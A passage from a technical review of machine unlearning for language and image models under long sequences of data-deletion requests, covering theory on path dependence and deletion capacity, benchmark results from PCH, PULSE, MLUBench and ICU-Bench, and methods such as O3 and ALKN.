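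The table also allows a rough split between the damage each request does on its own and the damage from interaction between requests. NPO lost 0.041 on the first request. If removing each later group of authors from a fresh copy of the model caused the same loss, the five losses would add up to 0.21, but the sequence lost 0.34. On that assumption, interaction accounts for nearly two fifths of the damage.

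Some of the acceleration may come from the scoring. This utility score is a harmonic mean, which falls faster as one of its parts approaches zero. If eight of nine scores stay at 0.6 while the ninth falls from 0.4 to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1, the harmonic mean drops by 0.03, then 0.05, then 0.11. A model that loses the same amount on one kind of question at every request can therefore appear to be collapsing. Publishing the separate scores would show whether the losses are steady or accelerating.

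### Path dependence

Comparing a sequence of deletions with retrained models assumes that each step has one right model and that an unlearning method could reach it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that this assumption fails for a common class of methods, those that use only the finished model and the forget set. Developers train large models in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety. The order of the stages affects the weights, but these methods have no information about that order.

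They call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO do. An unlearned model counts as equivalent to the retrained one if the average squared distance between their predictions on $m$ test points is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i) \right\|^2 \le \varepsilon$$

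The proof uses linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Two models train on the same datasets, one on A and then B, the other on B and then A, with each stage penalised for moving far from the last. They then undergo the same gradient ascent on a forget set of $k$ examples $(X, y)$. With step size $\eta$, one update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top (X\theta_{t-1} - y)$$

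Subtract this equation for one model from the same equation for the other, and $y$ cancels. The difference $\Delta_t$ between their weights follows

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)\,\Delta_{t-1}, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X$$

Since $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, each step enlarges the part of the difference that the forget set touches. Yu and colleagues show that the distance between the two models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as $(1+\rho_\star)^{2t}$ for some positive $\rho_\star$. If $\rho_\star$ is 0.1, ten steps multiply this bound by 6.7 and fifty steps by almost 14,000, and two models that far apart cannot both be close to a single retrained model.

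They also tested language models, since these are not linear regressions. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, with a safety dataset that teaches refusals placed anywhere from first to last. They then ran one epoch of unlearning on the refusals. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety data came first and by 2.9 when it came last. NPO lowered it by 2.2 and 0.7 respectively. In most tests, the most recently learned material was unlearned most slowly, but not with SimNPO on the Qwen models. The effect of unlearning on scores in a school mathematics test also differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

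This result concerns the order of training, and Yu and colleagues did not vary the order of deletion requests. But the subtraction above works for any two starting models, so in the linear case it also applies to deletion order. Suppose Alice's data are removed before Bob's in one copy of a model and after Bob's in another. Both copies should now match the same retrained model, but gradient ascent will generally leave them with different weights. If Carol's request comes next, gradient ascent enlarges any part of that difference that affects predictions on her data. A test that runs its requests in one order therefore measures only one of the possible outcomes.

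The theorem does not cover methods that use a retain set, change the original training or carry a formal guarantee. Nearly every method that kept a useful amount of utility on TOFU and MUSE has a retain-set term, which pulls different models towards the same retained answers, though only on the text it covers. The growing bound also applies only after enough steps, and practical runs are short, although in the fine-tuning experiment different orders produced visible differences within one epoch.

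Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, find a related obstacle. Different training sets can produce identical models that should become different after the same deletion. For example, a model that stores only the largest number in its training data stores 9 whether it was trained on 2 and 9 or on 7 and 9. If the 9 is deleted, retraining gives 2 in the first case and 7 in the second, but the original model is the same in both, so it can't be used to tell which result is correct. The paper derives limits on how closely a method can match retraining when it has access only to the model and the data to forget. It concludes that a model built for such deletions may have to keep more information about its training data than ordinary training does. Each new deletion request can require information that the model has already discarded.

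### Deletion capacity

Formal guarantees for deletion predate the language-model benchmarks, and one line of work asks how much a model can delete before its accuracy suffers. Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh (2021) start from a learning algorithm $A$ and an unlearning algorithm $\bar{A}$. After training on a dataset $S$ of $n$ examples, the developer keeps some side information $T(S)$. The pair satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $U$ of examples to delete and every set $W$ of possible models,

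$$\Pr\left[\bar{A}(U, A(S), T(S)) \in W\right] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\left[\bar{A}(\emptyset, A(S \setminus U), T(S \setminus U)) \in W\right] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. In words, an observer can barely tell a model that deleted $U$ from one that never saw it. (The $\varepsilon$ here is separate from the tolerance in the previous subsection.)

The deletion capacity of a learning algorithm and its unlearning algorithm is the largest number of examples they can forget while the expected loss on new data stays within a margin $\gamma$ of the best achievable. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates this definition for data drawn independently from one distribution. Capacity concerns the total amount deleted, so it is closer to scalability than to sustainability.

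One way to satisfy the definition is to train with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example can change the model much. The unlearning step then does nothing, because the model barely depended on the deleted examples. The noise lowers accuracy, however. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the gap between the known upper and lower bounds on how many deletions this approach can support. Ignoring constants, the number of deletions that Sekhari and colleagues obtained from differential privacy grows as $n/\sqrt{d}$ for a model with $d$ weights, while their own algorithm, designed for unlearning, reaches $n/d^{1/4}$. Even an algorithm that keeps all the remaining data can support only a limited number of deletions, as *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) explains in its account of Sekhari and colleagues'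 theorems.

### Guarantees for long sequences

Neel and colleagues (2021) studied repeated deletions directly and gave algorithms whose error does not grow with the number of requests. The idea rests on the shape of the loss. If the loss is strongly convex and smooth, it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and each step of gradient descent with a suitable step size shrinks the distance to that point by some factor $c < 1$. Deleting one example moves the lowest point by at most a small amount $\Delta$. Let $e_t$ be the model's distance from the lowest point after deletion $t$. With $k$ descent steps on the remaining data after each deletion,

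$$e_t \le c^k\left(e_{t-1} + \Delta\right)$$

and a model that starts at the lowest point never strays further than

$$\frac{c^k}{1 - c^k}\,\Delta$$

If $k$ steps halve the distance, the remaining error is at most $\Delta$, the effect of a single deletion, even after a million requests. A fixed amount of random noise can then hide this error.

An unlearning method that only uses gradient ascent on the forget set carries its earlier errors forward and can enlarge them, while a method that descends on all the remaining data keeps correcting them. In the linear example of Yu and colleagues, ascent multiplies differences between models by $I + M$. Descent on the same loss would multiply them by $I - M$, which would shrink them if the steps were small enough.

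Large language models do not meet the conditions behind these results. Their loss is not convex, so there is no single lowest point to return to. They are trained in stages on different data, not on independent draws from one distribution. Descent on the remaining data would require going through trillions of tokens again, while a retain-set term covers only a tiny sample. The theory is also stated in terms of deleted examples, but one person's information may be scattered across many documents. Jang and colleagues raise a similar objection to differential privacy, which requires clear boundaries around what is private, and ordinary language does not have them.

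Gupta and colleagues (2021) addressed deletion requests that people choose after seeing the model's outputs. A guarantee that holds for a fixed list of requests can fail for these adaptive requests. According to *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* (2022), their solution uses differential privacy to turn guarantees for fixed sequences into guarantees for adaptive ones. Requests to a chatbot company are likely to be adaptive, since people often learn from a model's answers that it has information about them. TOFU and MUSE fix their forget sets in advance, so a method's scores on them are not evidence of how well it handles adaptive requests.

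## What happens over tens and hundreds of requests

The four requests in MUSE and the five in Wuerkaixi and colleagues' TOFU sequence are too few to show whether the loss of utility is steady or compounds. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 include 100 requests or more.

A model can fail in three ways over a long sequence of deletion requests. It can lose general abilities, such as answering school-level questions or writing a coherent sentence. It can lose knowledge closely related to the deleted data, such as facts about people who never asked for removal but whose records resemble those of people who did. Facts deleted at request 3 can also return by request 50. A collapse in general ability can hide this return, because a model that writes gibberish reveals nothing, and many metrics count gibberish as forgetting.

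### PCH: 300 requests of one item each

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT*, introduce the longest of these tests, a benchmark called PCH. It contains 600 texts written by GPT-4o: 200 profiles of invented people, 200 imitations of copyrighted papers and code, and 200 pieces of harmful content, such as rumours and hate speech but not weapons knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned each model on all 600 texts, then deleted one text per request, up to 300. They scored the model after every 60 requests and averaged the results over five runs. Because each request deletes one text, the number of requests and the amount of deleted text increase together, so the design cannot separate their effects.

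Each model gets three scores on a set of questions: the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and the share of tokens predicted correctly. Let $F$ be the geometric mean of the three on everything deleted so far, $R$ the same mean on the retain set, and $F^*$ and $R^*$ the values for the retrained model. Then

$$\text{Forget Degree} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F^*} - 1\right|\right)$$

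$$\text{Retain Utility} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{R}{R^*} - 1\right|\right)$$

A model identical to the retrained one scores 1 on both. Unlike many forgetting scores, Forget Degree penalises a model for forgetting too much. If $F^*$ is 0.4, a model with $F = 0.3$ has forgotten too much and one with $F = 0.5$ has forgotten too little, and both score 0.75. A collapsed model with $F = 0$ and a model that still remembers the texts well enough to reach $F = 0.8$ both score 0.

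In the tables below, each cell gives Forget Degree, then Retain Utility, except in the last two columns, which give accuracy after 300 requests on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working. O3 and ALKN (introduced by Wuerkaixi and colleagues) are earlier methods for repeated requests, and FIT is the paper's own. PISCES edits the parts of a model that hold a particular concept. The paper gives no general test scores for O3, which doesn't work with the testing software.

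Llama-3-8B:

| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
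| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Random labels | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.8 | 0.0 |
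| PISCES | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| O3 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.63 | – | – |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Qwen3-14B:

| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | MMLU | GSM8K |
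|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.51 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
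| NPO | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.60 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| Random labels | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| PISCES | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
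| O3 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.75 | – | – |
| FIT | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.78 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent had already failed by the first checkpoint, and the model's final MMLU score of 24.4 is about what guessing among four options would give. In a separate run on Yi-6B, gradient ascent began to collapse after roughly 25 requests. Qwen3-14B lasted longer, reaching zero only by request 180. A larger model may absorb more damage, but these models also differ in developer and training.

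The methods that survive the first 60 requests mostly do not degrade at an increasing rate. FIT's Retain Utility on Llama falls from 0.88 to 0.71 between requests 60 and 120 and then stays there. ALKN loses about 0.045 per 60 requests on average, and O3's losses slow down. NPO's accelerating losses over five TOFU requests are therefore a poor guide to how every method behaves over hundreds. The ranking of the leading methods is also uncertain, because at 300 requests on Llama the paper reports overlapping Forget Degrees of 0.73 ± 0.05 for FIT and 0.64 ± 0.07 for O3.

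MMLU can miss a serious loss of general ability. After gradient ascent with the KL term, Qwen3-14B scores 68.1 on MMLU, twelve points below the retrained model, but zero on GSM8K. It can still pick a plausible option from a list but can no longer write out a solution.

On Llama, Forget Degree ($F$) and Retain Utility ($R$) never differ by more than 0.07 for any method at any checkpoint. Two scores meant to measure different things should diverge more often. One explanation is that the methods mainly damage the model as a whole, which would lower $F$ and $R$ in similar proportion because the deleted and retained texts are random halves of the same collection.

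The reference scores are approximate too. Instead of training a new reference for every checkpoint, Xu and colleagues interpolate between the model before unlearning and one retrained model. They argue that comparisons between methods are still fair because every method faces the same reference. But the scores use absolute distance, so a different reference can change which method ranks higher. If one method has $F = 0.4$ and another has $F = 0.6$, the first wins 0.89 to 0.67 with a reference of 0.45, but the second wins 0.91 to 0.73 with a reference of 0.55.

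### Scores that rise again

On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent seems to do as badly as plain gradient ascent after 60 requests. By request 300, however, it has a Forget Degree of 0.55 and an MMLU score of 62.2, equal to ALKN's. The method would therefore have been rejected in a test that stopped at 60 requests, but ranked well ahead of NPO in one that covered only request 300.

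The paper does not explain the recovery. The most likely cause is the retain-set term. Once the model performs badly on the retained texts, their loss is high and its gradient is large, so each further request also repairs some of the damage. The retain set also shrinks from 540 texts to 300 over the sequence, so training may cover more of what the evaluators score.

The rising Forget Degree is harder to interpret, because a model can get a similar score by forgetting too much or too little. Suppose the retrained model scores 0.3 on the deleted texts and 0.9 on the retained ones. A model that scores 0.165 on the deleted texts has forgotten too much and gets a Forget Degree of 0.55. A model that scores 0.43 on both sets gets a Forget Degree of 0.57 and a Retain Utility of 0.48, which is also close to the published pair. This second model would have regained some of what it was supposed to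 lose. Publishing $F$ and $F^*$ separately would show which of the two happened.

Other models do not consistently show this recovery. On Yi-6B the same method's Forget Degree rises from 0.52 to 0.67, and on Qwen3-14B it falls from 0.87 to 0.52. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B it rises from 0.02 to 0.43 by request 180, falls to 0.08 at 240, and rises to 0.24 at 300. This model scores 68.7 on a test of common sense, not far below the retrained model's 75.3, but 24.6 on MMLU and 1.1 on GSM8K. Even if a model recovers late, a company would have had to run the broken model in the meantime.

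### PULSE: people removed from a model that reads images

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning on LLaVA-v1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. It fine-tuned the model on 100 invented people, each with a face and ten questions, and then removed 50 of them. Removing all 50 in one run lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%. When the same people were removed in five successive runs of ten, the model lost almost all its general ability.

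Both procedures used the same amount of data, so this is good evidence that splitting the deletion did harm. However, Kawakami and colleagues did not match them on how much the model forgot, and the five runs may have involved more training in total.

Accuracy on closely related knowledge drops much sooner. In a separate test of gradient ascent, MMBench fell from 75.1 to 71.1, while accuracy on image questions about the retained people fell from 70.0 to 14.8, so checking MMBench alone would have missed most of the damage. Kawakami and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the similarity between the retained people and those to be forgotten.

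Invented people may also be easier to remove than real ones. When Kawakami and colleagues removed 20 real celebrities, whom the model knew from its original training, a single run cut its MMBench score by over 90%. They suggest that a model learns to link a real person with many other things during that training, which makes it hard to remove only the person.

### MLUBench: refusals and gibberish

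Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) also use real subjects in *MLUBench*, which covers 127 well-known entities in nine classes, such as films, buildings and animals, with 5,105 images and 15,414 question-answer pairs. They kept only questions that two sizes of LLaVA already answered correctly, and split the entities into four tasks, A to D, each with its own forget set and retain set. After each task, they retested the model on all the earlier ones.

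No retrained model exists to compare against for facts learned in the original training, so GPT-4o judges the answers. It rates how well the model refuses questions on the forget set and how correct its answers are on the retain set. Li and colleagues call the refusal rating forget quality, but it is unrelated to TOFU's measure of the same name, which is a p-value. The table tracks task A on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, with all scores out of 1.

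| After unlearning | Gradient ascent: refusal | Correct | NPO: refusal | Correct | Preference optimization: refusal | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.380 | 0.120 | 0.420 | 0.238 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Task B | 0.195 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Task C | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Task D | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

Gradient ascent's refusal score on the first task falls from 0.38 to 0.01, which Li and colleagues present as cumulative degradation of forgetting. Made-up answers and gibberish also score zero, so the drop does not show that the deleted facts came back. Other results suggest that the model was producing gibberish. After three rounds of gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent, it answered a question about a film's director with repetitive nonsense. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthful answers,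 also fell from about 0.5 to almost zero over the sequence.

Gradient ascent does most of its damage on the first task. The score on retained questions should start near 1, given how Li and colleagues chose them, and it falls to 0.12 after that task. Accumulation is clearer in the larger LLaVA, which after gradient ascent scores 0.384 on task A's retained questions following the first task and 0.010 following the second.

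Preference optimization, which trains the model to decline questions, produces the opposite pattern. Its refusal score on task A rises with every later task, while the share of correct answers about retained entities halves, because the model is learning to refuse everything. This looks like better forgetting when forgetting is measured by refusals, so the utility column is essential.

Li and colleagues argue that repeated unlearning causes a problem specific to multimodal models by breaking the alignment between images and language. Performance still collapsed when they updated only the language part or only the vision part. The distance between the model's average representations of images and of text grew by 5 to 9% after unlearning. This is some evidence for misalignment, but such a small change may not explain a near-total collapse, and text-only models also collapse on PCH. The collapse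 itself persisted when they changed the order of the tasks or used a split into five tasks instead of four.

### ICU-Bench: 100 requests from 700 people

*ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete design. It uses 1,000 fictitious medical reports and labour contracts, generated as document images, with 16,000 questions about them. Each of the 100 requests removes seven people. After every request, the benchmark measures forgetting on the people in that request and on everyone removed so far. After every tenth request, it also tests the model on retained people, past and present, and on general questions about images. Many questions come with the relevant field of the document masked, so that the model has to answer from memory. A separate score from 0 to 2 measures fluency, to detect models that produce gibberish.

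They find that methods that work on the current request often fail, over long sequences of requests, to keep earlier deletions forgotten or to preserve retained knowledge. They also find that for some methods, low accuracy on the people whose data was deleted comes only from badly damaging the model.

One of their measures can mislead. With $A_b$ for masked-image accuracy on the retain set after batch $b$ and $B$ batches in all, the Retain Stability Rate is

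$$RSR = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=2}^{B}\left|A_b - A_{b-1}\right|$$

and lower values count as more stable. With ten batches, a model that slides evenly from 90 to 45 gets an RSR of 5. A model that alternates between 85 and 90 also gets 5 and has lost almost nothing. A model that collapses to zero before the first checkpoint gets a perfect score of zero. The measure is useful only beside the accuracy itself.

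*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports further results for ICU-Bench. The table, taken from that paper, gives Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on image questions. Each cell shows accuracy on questions first about the people being removed in the current batch, then about the retained people.

| Method | 10 requests | 20 | 50 | 100 |
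|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.1 / 88.9 | 87.9 / 88.4 | 89.0 / 88.6 | 89.1 / 88.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent | 69.3 / 71.6 | 21.8 / 60.0 | 15.2 / 47.8 | 25.3 / 45.5 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 46.6 / 79.3 | 24.3 / 43.8 | 3.8 / 13.8 | no valid result |
| MANU | 71.9 / 71.5 | 60.0 / 59.8 | 23.9 / 25.5 | 21.8 / 25.2 |
| MCU | 23.7 / 91.6 | 29.4 / 86.1 | 31.4 / 85.4 | 28.7 / 75.6 |

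Gradient ascent and NPO alone gave no valid result even at ten requests, because training was unstable or the model collapsed. MANU, a method made for multimodal models, lowers accuracy on the deleted people from 71.9 to 21.8. But its accuracy on retained people is nearly the same as on deleted people at every checkpoint, so it does not distinguish between the two groups. MCU, the paper's own method, merges separately trained updates and does much better, though it also loses 16 points on retained people between requests 10 and 100.

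Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. After 20 requests, MANU's accuracy on retained people was 59.8 on questions with images but still 93.4 on text-only questions. By request 50, the text-only score had dropped to 45.0. The table covers only the current batch, so it doesn't show whether earlier deletions lasted.

### Image generators

Models that produce images show similar damage. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that existing methods soon made a model forget concepts it should keep and generate poor images. The paper attributes this to the weights drifting further from their starting point with every request, and to each removal interfering with concepts close in meaning. These causes correspond roughly to the losses of general ability and of closely related knowledge. Simple limits on changes to the weights restored much of the performance,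 which suggests that the damage is avoidable.

Forgetting scores are as easy to misread for image models as for text models. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) removed 50 images one after another from models trained on faces and on small photographs of objects. Good unlearning scores sometimes came with a severe loss of image quality. By contrast, in a test on 48 images that the generator Stable Diffusion had memorised, the naive baseline largely kept its general quality but removed little of the memorised material.

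### Which failures each benchmark can detect

| Benchmark | General ability | Closely related knowledge | Earlier forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, four requests | not measured | questions on retained news | allowed by the definition, not measured |
| PCH, 300 requests | three tests, after the last request only | Retain Utility every 60 requests | pooled over all deletions, without showing direction |
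| PULSE, five requests | MMBench after each request | other invented people | one score for all the people to forget |
| MLUBench, four requests | TruthfulQA and MMBench | retained entities for each task | refusals on each earlier task, where gibberish also scores zero |
| ICU-Bench, 100 requests | general image questions every ten requests | current and earlier retain sets | all earlier deletions, after each request |

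There is strong evidence that models lose closely related knowledge, since every text and multimodal benchmark in the table measures this loss and finds it. General collapse is also well documented, at least for gradient ascent and NPO. There is much less evidence that deleted facts return on their own. ICU-Bench is the only one of these benchmarks that tests for this directly, and Jang and colleagues found that deleted chunks stayed forgotten over a short sequence. An average over all deleted items could also hide a return, because it would barely change if a model regained everything from its first ten requests out of 300.

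### Reversible and irreversible collapse

A model that has collapsed may still contain what it was asked to forget. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, test this by briefly fine-tuning the model after unlearning to see what comes back. Let $E$ be a score on some task, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the model before unlearning, after it, and after the extra training. The collapse is reversible if

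$$E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0)$$

and irreversible if

$$E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0)$$

The experiments used six or 100 successive deletion requests and several learning rates. Yi-6B had to forget research abstracts and computer code, and was scored on how accurately it predicted retained text. Qwen-2.5-7B had to forget mathematics problems, and was scored on GSM8K, a math benchmark close to the deleted material. All rows use gradient ascent.

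| Model | Learning rate | Requests | Before | After unlearning | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.000005 | 6 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.000005 | 100 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Yi-6B | 0.00003 | 6 | 65.5 | 36.1 | 58.7 |
| Yi-6B | 0.00003 | 100 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Yi-6B | 0.000005 | 100 | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |

Both Qwen models score zero after unlearning. Retraining restores the one that had six requests but does not improve the one that had 100, so more requests can make damage permanent. However, at a sixth of the learning rate, Yi-6B recovers fully even after 100 requests (last row).

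Xu and colleagues examined the models' internal representations of text to find out why. In reversible cases, the representations stayed largely intact and small changes to weights near the output were enough to scramble the words, whereas in irreversible cases the representations had changed across many layers. Membership tests don't distinguish the two cases. After 100 requests at the high learning rate and then retraining, Yi-6B's membership score had risen back to 74.5, above its original 70.8, but its accuracy on retained text was 1.8%.

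A person who asks for deletion wants the model to permanently lose their data and nothing else, which Xu and colleagues call irreversible forgetting. Neither kind of collapse achieves this. After a reversible collapse, the model is useless until someone retrains it, and it may then produce the deleted material again.

Some of the zeros on PCH could be of this kind. The PCH experiments used a learning rate of 0.000003, and at that rate Yi-6B recovered from 100 rounds of gradient ascent in the 2025 tests, though on different data. The FIT paper reports a retraining test on Llama-3-8B in which gradient ascent's Forget Degree stayed near zero after further training on retained or unrelated texts. The collapse may have been permanent, but the model could also have remembered all the deleted texts, because Forget Degree is also zero when a model scores at least twice as high on them as the retrained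 model.

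## Methods built for repeated requests

An ordinary unlearning method handles the tenth request like the first, regardless of how the first nine changed the model. Since 2024, researchers have proposed methods that account for earlier requests. Some restrict how a new request may change the weights. Others restart training from the original model for each request, or leave the original weights alone and block answers at query time. In their own developers' tests, these methods usually keep more utility than older ones. They also have drawbacks that a utility curve does not show, such as extra computation for every query.

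### O3: one adapter and many detectors

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, freeze the language model and put all the unlearning into a low-rank adapter. If a layer has weights $W$ and input $h$, its output for a query $x$ becomes

$$h' = Wh + w(x)\,AB\,h$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices (their shared dimension is only 8) and $w(x)$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. For each request, training adjusts $A$ and $B$ so that the model meets forget-set questions with random labels or "I don't know". The method, called O3, needs no retain set.

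One adapter serves all the requests, so training for a new request could overwrite what the adapter learned from the last. O3 discourages this with a penalty,

$$L_t = L_{refuse} + 0.1\,\left\|A_{t-1}^\top A_t\right\|^2$$

which is zero when the columns of the new $A$ lie at right angles to those of the old one. The penalty only compares neighbouring requests. Nothing in it keeps the third request from interfering with the first.

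The weight $w(x)$ comes from a set of detectors, one per request, that estimate whether a query resembles the deleted data. Each detector is a small text model fine-tuned on 80% of that request's forget set. At every layer, it computes the query's distance from the centre of the forget-set representations, adjusted for their spread, and the query's similarity to the closest forget-set example. A classifier then fits a sphere around the forget set's scores, and the query's distance from the sphere's surface determines the weight. Every query passes through all the detectors, and the largest weight applies.

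The published formula for this last step amounts to $w = \sigma(10(1 - |p - p'|))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $p$ and $p'$ are probabilities. The inner expression is never negative, so $w$ never falls below 0.5, and even an unrelated query would get at least half of the adapter. O3's scores on unrelated questions barely change, so the code probably differs from the formula.

Gao and colleagues used the 1%, 5% and 10% splits of TOFU as three successive deletion requests for Llama-2-7B. The table shows accuracy on the forget set and on the retained authors. SOPO is an earlier method that trains a model to refuse, using a second-order optimiser.

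| Method | Forget set, request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Retained authors, request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 85.0 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.0 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 81.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent | 78.1 | 62.5 | 16.5 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 19.0 |
| SOPO | 25.6 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 83.7 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
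| O3 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |

O3 loses less than one point on the retained authors, and the competing methods had a retain set to help them. The target model's forget-set accuracy changes from request to request, so each column evidently covers only the data in the current request, and the table doesn't show whether the first two authors stayed forgotten. The requests also grow from 40 to 400 pairs, so the effect of repetition can't be separated from the effect of size.

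O3 was less consistent on a task where the model sorts users' messages by intent. Gao and colleagues removed three domains in turn. Accuracy on each domain was almost 100% before unlearning, and right after that domain was removed it was 10.3% for work, 50.5% for travel and 40.6% for home.

Gao and colleagues report that O3 adds 5.6% to the computation for each query. Their main test sequences have three or four requests. If this overhead grows in proportion to the number of detectors, each request adds between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points, and a hundred requests would more than double the computation. The company must also store some data for each deleted example, because the detectors compare every query with the closest deleted example. The original weights still contain all the deleted data, so anyone who can run the model without its adapter can recover it.

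### ALKN: milder updates to different weights

Wuerkaixi and colleagues, who traced part of the damage from repetition to over-unlearning of half-forgotten data, designed ALKN to correct for it. ALKN works in an indirect way. It first trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, so that the copy knows the data even better, and then subtracts the change from the current model:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \lambda\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{t-1})$$

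Here $\theta_{ft}$ denotes the weights of the copy and $\lambda$ the strength of the subtraction. Training the copy has a natural end, unlike gradient ascent, because no probability can exceed 1.

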